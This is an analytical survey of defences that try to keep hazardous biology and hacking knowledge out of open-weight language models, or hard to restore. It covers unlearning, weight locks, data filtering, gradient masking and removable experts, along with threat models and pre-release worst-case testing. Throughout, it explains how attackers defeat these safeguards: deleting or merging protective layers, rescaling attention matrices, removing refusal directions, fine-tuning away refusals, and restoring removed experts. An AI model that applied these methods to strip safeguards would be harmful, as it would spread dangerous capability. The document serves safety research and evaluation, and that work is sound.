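With α = 0 the network is unchanged, and with α and β both at 1 it starts from scratch. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest, UNDO made the small models as robust as retraining them on perfectly filtered data did, with 60–80% of the computing power. For a large model, that would still be most of the computation needed to train it again. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one needs much less extra computation, since it only has to unlearn the material first.

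The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge in a realistic model. Lee and colleagues reduced every weight in Google's Gemma-2-2B by a quarter, added no noise, and repaired the model. Relearning became slower, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. They suspect that they trained too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. A developer could pay for more training, but these results don't show how much that would help.

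*Distance Is Not Enough* proposes looking at which weights unlearning changed to predict a model's resistance before anyone runs an attack. A large overall change can be a misleading sign of resistance if it falls mostly on weights the model needs for other tasks. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) focuses on the minor components of a model's internal vectors, but describes the rapid relearning of unlearned models as poorly understood.

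### A lock on top of hidden knowledge

A developer could unlearn the dangerous material and then change the architecture to stop anyone from restoring it. Rosati and colleagues did this by applying SpecDef to a model already treated with ELM. But an attacker who merges SpecDef's added layers is left with the ELM model, which reaches a score of 60% after about 20 to 30 training steps at ordinary learning rates.

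DLR-Lock's chains are harder to undo, but the lock can only multiply the resources an attacker needs for training. Even with the 25-fold increase estimated for Qwen3-0.6B, the single training step in Che's experiment would take only as many resources as 25 ordinary steps. Removing directions from RMU's activations requires no training.

The same lock would give more protection to a model that had really lost the knowledge. The attacker would have to find the dangerous material and teach it to the model from scratch, and the lock would make every step of that training harder.

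DLR-Lock might help remove hidden knowledge, because it replaces each MLP with newly trained layers. If the developer unlearned the model first, some of the knowledge that remained hidden might not transfer to the new layers, as in Lee's experiments. But Lee's new networks learned only from the final outputs, while DLR-Lock's chains first learn to reproduce the vectors inside the old network, and those vectors could carry hidden knowledge. DLR-Lock also keeps the original attention weights. A relearning test on a model that was unlearned before it was locked could show whether the knowledge was removed, but Apple's experiments do not include one.

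## Is knowledge kept out of the released weights harder to restore?

Relearning attacks succeed against unlearned models because the weights still contain the knowledge. If the released weights never contained it, an attacker can't recover it by deleting a layer, merging two matrices or removing a direction, because these edits only alter what the developer published. The attacker has to find the dangerous material elsewhere and train the model on it.

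A developer can leave dangerous text out of the training data, or gather the dangerous knowledge in one part of the network and remove that part before release. With the second method, an attacker can't put the removed part back because the download doesn't include it, whereas they can delete the protective layers in *Gradient Immunity*.

### Filtering the training text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the first method on hazardous biology. Its filter first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. A small classifier then determines which of the rest to discard, using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

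The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and others on filtered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of those in the main training stage. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the choices and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second version.

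The team then fine-tuned the models for two passes over the same 24,453 documents. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the trained defences in the comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore any hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's internal vectors for dangerous text.

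Ten thousand steps is not much for a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the bottleneck. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, although an attacker would not need the tests. Dangerous material should also be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless stand-ins in WMDP.

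### Information supplied by the user

A model can also use knowledge from its prompt that is missing from its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented models from using the abstract in this way, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

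The team points out that an attacker who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when a single abstract answers the question, but less so for a project that draws on dozens of papers, where a capable model could explain them and spot mistakes. The test did not cover such projects.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. A developer who filters the data therefore still needs refusal training, despite its weaknesses.

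### Does missing information guarantee slow learning?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenge the explanation for these results in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They use mutual information, the measure behind Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, to argue that a model whose weights contain no information about a harmful dataset may still learn that dataset quickly.

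A small construction proves the point. Suppose an input x is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is x itself. The model computes ax, and the developer releases it with a = 0. Its output is always 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The developer trained only the model's other weights, on harmless data, so the weights contain no information about the harmful dataset either. The loss is

(a − 1)²/2,

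and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore sets a to 1, and the model gets every answer right.

A second construction shows the reverse. A model with one weight is trained on a harmful example whose label is 1 or −1, then on harmless examples that pull the weight towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 harmless steps, the weight ends at about 0.012 or −0.012. Its sign still reveals the label, but retraining the model on the harmful example has to move the weight almost as far as if the model had never been trained on it.

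These constructions rule out a guarantee based on information alone, but they do not show that a filtered language model relearns biology quickly. In the first construction, the input already contains the answer, and the model only has to learn to output it. By contrast, a question about a virus does not contain the mutation that the model needs to name.

Some real tasks resemble the construction. In another experiment, the team taught a small language model called BERT-Tiny to recognise world and business news. A copy with no training on those categories learned them in about 75 steps, while a network with random weights had not learned them after 1,000. General language skills evidently explain most of this speed, although the model's original training text may have included news. Keeping material out of training should therefore protect isolated facts better than skills that a model can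 build from its other abilities.

### Rescaling the filtered model

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also tested the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. Attention compares tokens by multiplying a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another. If someone multiplies the query matrices by 8 and divides the key matrices by 8, every product stays the same, and so do the model's outputs. The rescaling does change training. With plain gradient descent, it has the same effect as a learning rate 64 times higher for the key matrices and 64 times lower for the query matrices. An attacker can rescale the matrices in one pass over the weights, without any data.

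The researchers fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs, except the last column, which gives the median.

| Model | Query matrices multiplied by | Score on training questions | Score on other questions | Steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
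| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the developers happened to scale the weights.

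The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. A model can do well on training questions by memorising them, and the filtered model was still six points behind on questions it had not been trained on. There were only 100 of those questions, so the remaining gap could be due to chance, but so could part of the improvement. More importantly, the researchers never rescaled the unfiltered model to make it learn faster. They argue that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest-learning version an attacker can reach, and a comparison should apply that rule to both models. If the unfiltered model also improved with a better scale, the original gap could reappear.

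The attack also used 293 steps on test questions, whereas the one in *Deep Ignorance* used up to 10,000 steps on scientific text. Practice questions can teach a model how to take the test, including by choosing the longest answer, and this experiment used the full question set. Still, the rescaling result shows that an attacker can do better than a test at the original scale suggests. *Deep Ignorance* had already warned that other attacks would probably extract more from its models than its own did. The October paper's closing discussion is more cautious and describes the result as a limit on guarantees rather than on the usefulness of filtering.

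The same filtered model resisted relearning less well in an earlier experiment. Rosati and colleagues included it in the relearning tests of their February paper on SpecDef, where it started at 40.8% on WMDP-Bio. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. At 0.00003, it passed 60% after about 126 steps, which was roughly twice as long as TAR lasted at that rate but far short of 10,000 steps. Choosing the longest answer cannot explain a score above 60%, so the model must have learned something else from the questions.

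That experiment does not show how much of the delay came from filtering, because it has no results for the unfiltered model. The researchers note only that the unfiltered model also learns little at learning rates below 0.00001, so slow learning at those rates would not be evidence that the filter works. Comparing the filtered model with the untreated Llama-3.1-8B in the same tests would be misleading, since Llama is a different and more capable model.

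The October experiment provides part of the missing comparison. At the original scale, the unfiltered model reached 60% on the training questions in 125 steps and the filtered one in 150. The researchers checked the scores only every 25 steps, so the difference is a single checking interval. The gap was much larger on unfamiliar questions, where the filtered model scored almost 15 points lower. Filtering seems to have done little to stop the model memorising questions and more to stop it answering new ones, as one would expect if it lacked the background knowledge.

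### Training a part that the developer can cut out

A model learns something from every dangerous document that a filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, propose a method that tolerates such mistakes, called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training begins, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the dangerous subject. In the larger of their two main models, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons.

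The developer then sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently:

- Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved part.
- Text labelled as harmless runs through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the model learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Like the gate in *Gradient Immunity*, this method blocks selected gradients, but here the developer controls the training software, and the masking is finished before an attacker downloads the model.

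The unlabelled text can contain dangerous documents that the developer missed. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it responds most strongly to such documents and so absorbs most of the knowledge in them. Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaked into the rest of the network by training a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With a filter that missed the same text, the leakage would by definition be 100%.

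Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, the method would work well on large models, but the largest model tested was about a hundredth the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*.

The team also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles. The table compares the removal method with two filters and with RMU.

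| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 50 |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million | 325 |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million | 350 |
| Gradient masking | 92 million | 350 |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The attacker therefore needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained, which looks much more like learning a subject than remembering it. The model was also slightly worse in general, which may explain part of the delay. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with an equally weak model trained on text without biology articles, the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages.

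Gradient masking slowed training on general knowledge by 5% to 6%, but the model kept more of its medicine and chemistry knowledge than one trained with the stricter filter, though less than one trained with the filter that removed only biology. The models were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP-Bio, so the experiment did not directly test dangerous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method to fail, as filtering does, when a user puts the missing information in the prompt.

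The earlier a subject is separated from a model's other knowledge, the less damage removing it should do. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examines this by training six models with gradient masking applied for anywhere from none to all of their training steps. More masking separated biology more cleanly from other subjects. As the title indicates, unlearning does more damage to other knowledge when that knowledge is still entangled with what is being removed.

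### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Gradient masking requires training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to separate the knowledge in an already trained model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router that sends each token to only a few of them, for example 8 out of 256.

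REX adds eight experts to each layer. They begin as copies of the experts used more for dangerous text than for ordinary text, and the developer scales down the originals. During further training, dangerous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones, while the router learns to send the two kinds of text to different experts. The developer then deletes the new experts. Some dangerous knowledge remains, so the developer finishes with a light round of RMU.

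The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for three models. For the last two columns, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | Deleted, then RMU | Deleted, then RMU, after fine-tuning | RMU alone, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 78.8% |
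| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 71.5% |

Deleting the experts removes knowledge. Intern-S2's score barely changed when the researchers instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts. But deletion alone left all three models above 60%, and RMU produced most of the remaining drop. Harmless fine-tuning then returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their scores before RMU. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning undid the unlearning but not the deletion. Gemma 4 recovered less.

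The paper's headline result is better, with Qwen3.5 rising only to 42.8% after fine-tuning. The developer gets this result by putting the removed experts back, fine-tuning the complete model, and deleting the experts again. The experts absorb much of the dangerous knowledge that would otherwise return. This helps a developer who wants to fine-tune a model before publishing it. It gives no protection after publication, because an attacker has only the cut model, and the figure for that model is 63%. Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the cut model on dangerous text, which an attacker would do first.

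REX also damages related knowledge. The three models lost 20 to 22 points on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, and 1 to 3 points on the other subjects. Fine-tuning recovered some of this, but a hospital using such a model to draft discharge letters would probably notice the difference. Cybersecurity knowledge was easier to separate. After deletion and RMU, the models scored between 26% and 29% on the WMDP cybersecurity test, and harmless fine-tuning raised their scores only to about 36%.

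The method lets a developer keep a complete model for trusted users and publish the cut one, but the developer then has to protect the removed experts from theft. When the researchers put them back into the cut Qwen3.5 without any training, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. Anyone who obtained the removed experts could do the same to every public copy. Filtering leaves no removed experts to steal, although a developer who also trains an unfiltered model has to protect that model.

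### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot has tried withholding material on a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about three trillion parameters announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to concern that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking far more powerful.

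Constantin also reports Moonshot's claim that the model rivals the top American ones at coding. If the claim is true, it may limit what the removal can achieve, because a model that gets better at writing and debugging software probably also gets better at finding vulnerabilities in it. A developer could remove the ability to find vulnerabilities only by giving up much of what makes the model useful to programmers.

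The filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro also took place at a different stage than for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes in later training. If that is right, Moonshot withheld the material only in later training, and the base model may already have learned about cyberattacks from its original training text. Fine-tuning could then bring out that knowledge as well as teach new material.

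Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits, but Maier points out that nobody outside the company could check the launch figures until the weights came out. Even if accurate, those figures would describe the model only before anyone had tampered with it. To measure the protection, researchers would have to fine-tune the model on cyberattack material and record how much training it takes to restore its hacking ability to the level before the reduction. They would also have to run the same training on Kimi K3, because an attacker can start from whichever of the two public models reaches that level with less training.

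## What must a coherent threat model for open weights state?

Attackers can choose how to attack any defence, and they will use the easiest method. Several published defences held up in tests only because the tests excluded that method. A threat model should make such exclusions visible by stating what the attacker may change, what they know, what they can spend, what they want, whether they can share the result, and what the defence is claimed to achieve.

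### What the attacker holds and knows

With open weights, the attacker can change everything in the download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, ask developers to test safeguards against fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits), distillation, merging with other models, and the insertion of hidden triggers. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, developed the framework jointly. The list is a good start for testing, but it omits layer deletion, which defeats *Gradient Immunity*. A threat model is safer if it states that the attacker has all the files and a computer that will run any code, and includes every attack that this makes possible.

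The usual assumption about what an attacker knows comes from Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. A system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* applies this principle to open weights by assuming an attacker who knows the method and sees every published weight, but lacks the developer's private information.

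Unlike an encrypted message, an open-weight model must be usable by everyone without a key, so a secret can protect only something extra, such as the ability to fine-tune the model well, and only if nobody can work out the secret from the download. The original model can also serve as a secret. Muhamed and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle and tell their attacker about the decoys, but they withhold the original model, which has no decoys.

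### What the attacker can spend and wants

Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four groups. Ordinary users run unmodified models with published bypass tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain and re-engineer a whole model, and well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to a model developer's. Researchers' assumptions about attackers vary just as widely. Huang and colleagues give the attacker one data-centre processor, while Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, allow a seven-figure computing budget in dollars.

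A limit on the attacker's data gives little protection by itself because, as Tse and colleagues point out, an attacker can prompt the protected model to write the harmful training examples. Skill is easier to account for if the budget includes failed attempts. Apple's DLR-Lock paper does this by counting every trial run in an attacker's search for a good learning rate. But the next attacker may find the successful settings online and need only one run.

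The attacker's goal may be to unlock knowledge that the model refuses to share, to restore knowledge that unlearning suppressed, or to add an ability the model never had. A defence that makes one of these harder may do nothing about the others, so a claim of "tamper resistance" is too vague to test unless it names the goal. The threat model should also state how capable the edited model must be for the attack to succeed. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without regard to its other abilities, the resulting model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with every request but is too degraded to help with much. But an attacker who wants help with one narrow task may not mind a poor general score, so the best measure is the particular ability the attacker needs.

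The defence's guarantee needs a number, a unit and a list of the attacks it covers. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues distinguish a guarantee against one specified attack from a guarantee against a family of attacks. The second kind has to hold for the fastest attack in the family, so an average over many attacks can't establish it. If the guarantee is about how much compute an attack needs, it also has to count any computation done before training, such as rescaling the weights.

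### Powers granted for one attack apply to all

In a coherent threat model, any power the attacker has for one attack is available for every other attack, in any combination. For example, an attacker who can choose the training software for fine-tuning can also choose software that skips a gate, and one who can read and change the weights to restore knowledge can also multiply two neighbouring matrices together.

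In practice, a coherent threat model limits the attacker's resources and then includes every attack those resources allow. The limits can be narrow. A developer could promise protection against people who have only a laptop, and nobody could fairly object that a data centre would defeat it. A paper runs into problems when it excludes an attack that its own attacker could easily carry out. Huang and colleagues do this with deletion. Muhamed and colleagues exclude fine-tuning because they want to study the automated tools that remove refusals without training, which they consider the main form of tampering. But an attacker who can run a model on many prompts and edit its weights can often do a short fine-tuning run too. Their results are therefore better evidence about those tools than about the people who use them.

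### A formal definition of locking

The DLR-Lock paper turns these requirements into a formula. Let f be the original model and g the locked one. For a task T and a target score p, let C(g → p) be the cost of the cheapest strategy that brings g up to that score. The model is locked with a locking factor κ, greater than 1, if

C(g → p) ≥ κ × C(f → p)

for every task and every target. The cost is in hours of processor time. The locked model must also do nearly as well as the original on every task before anyone changes it.

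The definition includes the consistency rule because it uses whichever attack strategy needs the fewest resources, and the attacker may fine-tune, distil, rearrange the weights or combine these methods. Covering "every task" is also demanding, because κ can be no larger than the smallest ratio on any task. DLR-Lock's factor of 6.4 holds for Qwen3-0.6B and Wikipedia articles. Training the Apple team's own 8B model to recognise positive sentences takes only about 1.3 times as much arithmetic when the model is locked, even if it has to recompute its intermediate results, although the elapsed time rises more.

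The factor could be small for harmful requests as well. If removing a refusal direction works on a locked model, the factor for that goal is just the slowdown from running the locked model. For other targets, the factor is much larger. Direct fine-tuning never brought the locked Qwen3-0.6B to the original's best result on Wikipedia articles, so an attacker who wanted that result would probably have to undo the lock first, which would take the equivalent of about 50 ordinary fine-tuning runs or more. Developers would inform users better by reporting the factor for each task and target rather than one number.

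The definition also covers harmless tasks, so a method designed to allow harmless fine-tuning, such as SEAM, could not meet it even if the method worked perfectly.

### Is it fair to exclude attackers who can build a new model?

The definition applies only to attackers whose budget is far below the cost of pretraining a comparable model or distilling one from the locked model's outputs. The Apple team says these two costs are of the same order and that no defence can withstand an attacker who can afford either. Huang and colleagues also argue that a much richer attacker could train a separate harmful model. This is a fair limit on what any lock can achieve, since no lock can prevent distillation.

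But the definition excludes attacks that take as many resources as copying the whole model, and an attacker may want only one of its abilities. They could collect the locked model's answers on a single subject and use them to fine-tune another public model. This might take far fewer resources than a full copy, so it would fall within the permitted budget and the definition would have to count it. Apple's experiments do not include this attack. It would transfer general reasoning poorly, but it could work well for a narrow body of facts.

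The exclusion also needs a date. As chips and training methods improve, more people can afford to build a model of a given ability, while the released weights do not change. Someone the threat model excludes in 2026 may fall within it a few years later.

### What changes when attackers share

Tse and colleagues consider the connections between their four groups more important than any single group, because a professional team can remove a model's protections on behalf of ordinary users. The resources needed for the first attack are therefore separate from those everybody needs afterwards.

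Suppose fine-tuning an ordinary model for one task takes 10 processor-hours, a lock multiplies this by 6.4, and converting the locked model back into an ordinary one takes 1,000 processor-hours. An attacker can either fine-tune the locked model, using 64 processor-hours per task, or convert it once for 1,000 and then use 10 per task.

| Number of tasks | Hours if nobody unlocks the model | Hours if somebody unlocks it first |
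|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1,010 |
| 18 | 1,152 | 1,180 |
| 19 | 1,216 | 1,190 |
| 100 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 11,000 |

Unlocking the model saves time overall from the 19th task onward. These tasks can be spread across several people, since anyone who receives the unlocked copy needs only the original 10 hours per task. Over 1,000 tasks, the average time including the unlocking is 11 hours per task, so the lock has added 10%.

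In general, if unlocking costs U and ordinary fine-tuning costs c, unlocking pays once the number of tasks exceeds

U / ((κ − 1) × c).

Raising κ reduces the number of tasks needed to make unlocking worthwhile. If κ were 25 in the example, unlocking would be worthwhile from the fifth task, because each attacker would gain more from it. A developer who expects attackers to cooperate should therefore worry most about U. DLR-Lock's measurements for Qwen3-0.6B put κ at 6.4 and U at about 50 fine-tuning runs. With those values, unlocking would be worthwhile from the tenth task, or somewhat later if a full recovery takes more runs.

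If attackers all want the same thing, none of them has to unlock the model. One can spend 64 hours training the locked version to answer harmful requests and post the result, which the others can use without any training. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release. Those were cheap to make, so they don't show whether a volunteer would pay for 50 fine-tuning runs to undo a lock, but a company that sells models without refusals might pay for those runs.

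### The defences under one rule

The table applies the consistency rule to the defences discussed so far. The third column includes both attacks the developers openly exclude and attacks their tests leave out.

| Defence | Powers granted | Powers withheld or not tested | The claim, restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Immunity* | Any data, optimiser and software for training the open weights | Deleting, bypassing or replacing the added layers | Blocks harmful fine-tuning only if something else keeps the layers in place |
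| Layers sealed in hardware | Running the device and training the exposed layers | Reading the sealed layers and, in one design, measuring the chip's power use | Delays copying of the sealed layers, but not harmful training of the others |
| SpecDef | Any optimiser and learning rate | In the main tests, merging or splitting layers | Stops fine-tuning until someone merges or splits the layers |
| DLR-Lock | Full knowledge, any training method, reversing the lock | Converting only some chains, attacks without training, very large budgets | Makes fine-tuning more expensive until someone shares an unlocked copy |
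| Secret mask | All weights and gradients | Details of the method that are in the paper | Makes fine-tuning less effective for people who have not worked out the mask |
| Longer refusals, varied openings | Removing one direction | Removing several directions | Preserves more refusals against the simplest form of the attack |
| Refusal spread over neurons | Switching off thousands of neurons, removing one direction | Removing several directions | Resists pruning, and on some models the removal of one direction |
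| Decoys | Full knowledge, repeated estimates, weight edits | Fine-tuning, access to the original model | Slows attacks without training if the original was never public |
| Aliases, ART, INSEP | Estimating directions from the protected model | Optimising directions on the protected model | Weakens some attacks without training, but not fine-tuning |
| TAR, PATCHER | Fine-tuning like that in the simulations | Attacks of other kinds | Delays some fine-tuning attacks, in TAR's case with a large loss of ability |
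| RepNoise | Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples | High learning rates | Slows some fine-tuning at low learning rates |
| SEAM | Fine-tuning on harmful or mixed data | Training that deliberately preserves other abilities, removing a refusal direction | Spoils straightforward harmful fine-tuning |
| RMU, ELM, NPO | Prompts of any kind | Fine-tuning, editing activations | Hides knowledge from people who do not edit the model |
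| UNDO | Relearning by fine-tuning | Larger models | Slows relearning, sometimes for most of the price of retraining |
| Filtered training data | Long fine-tuning runs, dangerous text in the prompt | Rescaling the weights first | Makes the attacker supply the missing material, with no guaranteed delay |
| Gradient masking | Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Supplying the missing facts in the prompt | Does the same as filtering, so far only in small models |
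| REX | Harmless fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on dangerous text, stealing the removed experts | Removes part of the knowledge while the experts stay secret |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ordinary use | Any tampering | Has weaker hacking skills as released |

Most of the restated claims depend on a condition. Some conditions concern the released files, such as a layer being left in place, and the attacker can break those at will. Others concern things outside the files, such as a sealed chip, a set of removed experts or a collection of dangerous documents. These can fail too, but the attacker can't break them just by editing the files.

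### Measuring the worst case before release

Even a well-stated claim about a safeguard doesn't establish how much harm would follow if the safeguard failed. To find out, a developer can attack its own model before publishing it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tests under malicious fine-tuning are necessary for judging an open-weight model's worst-case risk.

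Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI with the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and good training software but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training favours the high-scoring ones. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering general ability.

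They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in two fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to find hidden text.

The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and using a browser. The hacking version hardly improved. No model in the comparison got through the simulated computer networks without hints, and the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge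 to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones.

According to OpenAI's model card, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method but not whether to release the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release.

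The advantage of this approach over testing a defence is that the result does not depend on the safeguard holding. However, it only estimates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not put back the biology text that OpenAI had cut from the original training data. That cut may not have mattered much, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without the reduction, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets. A larger gap is that the team used the best methods of 2025, while an attacker can apply later methods to the same weights.

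### The safety gap

A developer can also compare a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference the safety gap. No public test asks for real weapons advice and checks the answers, so the paper estimates dangerous capability by multiplying the rate at which the model complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on a test such as WMDP-Bio.

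Suppose a model complies with 10% of the requests and gets 70% of the test questions right. Its score is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If someone removes the safeguards and it complies with 90% and gets 68% right, the score rises to about 0.61. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.54. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on only 51 harmful requests with answers. The gap grew with model size because larger models get more of the test questions right, so removing their refusals raises their scores more.

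The gap is easy to misread without the two scores behind it. A model with no safeguards has a gap of zero because there is nothing to remove, and so does a model with perfect safeguards. A model that knows nothing dangerous has a small gap. The estimate is also flawed at the low end, because guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio. A model that complies with every request and knows nothing would therefore appear to have a capability of 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues describe their measure as a limited proxy, and it works best for comparing similar models.

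### What other models already offer

The harm a release adds also depends on what people can already download. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models came close to gpt-oss without similar fine-tuning. In external tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models.

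The same comparison can extend the definition of locking to cover all public models, because an attacker will start from whichever one offers the easiest route to their goal. The relevant measure is then the least effort needed from any of them. If an unprotected model can already do the job, even a perfect lock on an equally capable new model doesn't make the attacker's goal harder to reach. Protection is most useful on a model that can do something no other open model can. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend the most thorough checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well behind them.

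However, a developer who looks only at the added risk can justify almost any release. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say they added little risk. Wallace's team and Tse's both warn about this and want developers to consider the total risk too. Tse and colleagues would allow an unrestricted release only if the risk remains acceptable for versions with their safeguards removed and for maliciously fine-tuned versions. They suggest staged release or controlled access as options between unrestricted release and suspension. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, which gave it a chance to find problems but no control over copies made after publication.

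### Is it worth making attacks more expensive?

Making attacks harder is useful partly because most people are not professional teams. A lock or a filter may stop those who would try a published recipe once and give up. It can also delay the first copy with its safeguards removed, which helps if hospitals, software companies and laboratories use the time to improve their own defences. Tse and colleagues account for this adaptation in their method for setting risk limits, under which the same model can be too dangerous for an unprepared society and acceptable for one that has adapted.

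The case against is that tamper resistance weakens over time. Released weights stay fixed while researchers keep finding new attacks on them and computing gets cheaper. If the price of a given attack halved every year, a 25-fold increase in that price would be cancelled out in less than five years. Better AI systems can also do some of the engineering, so skill may not remain a barrier for long. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues, and small models are the cheapest to retrain.

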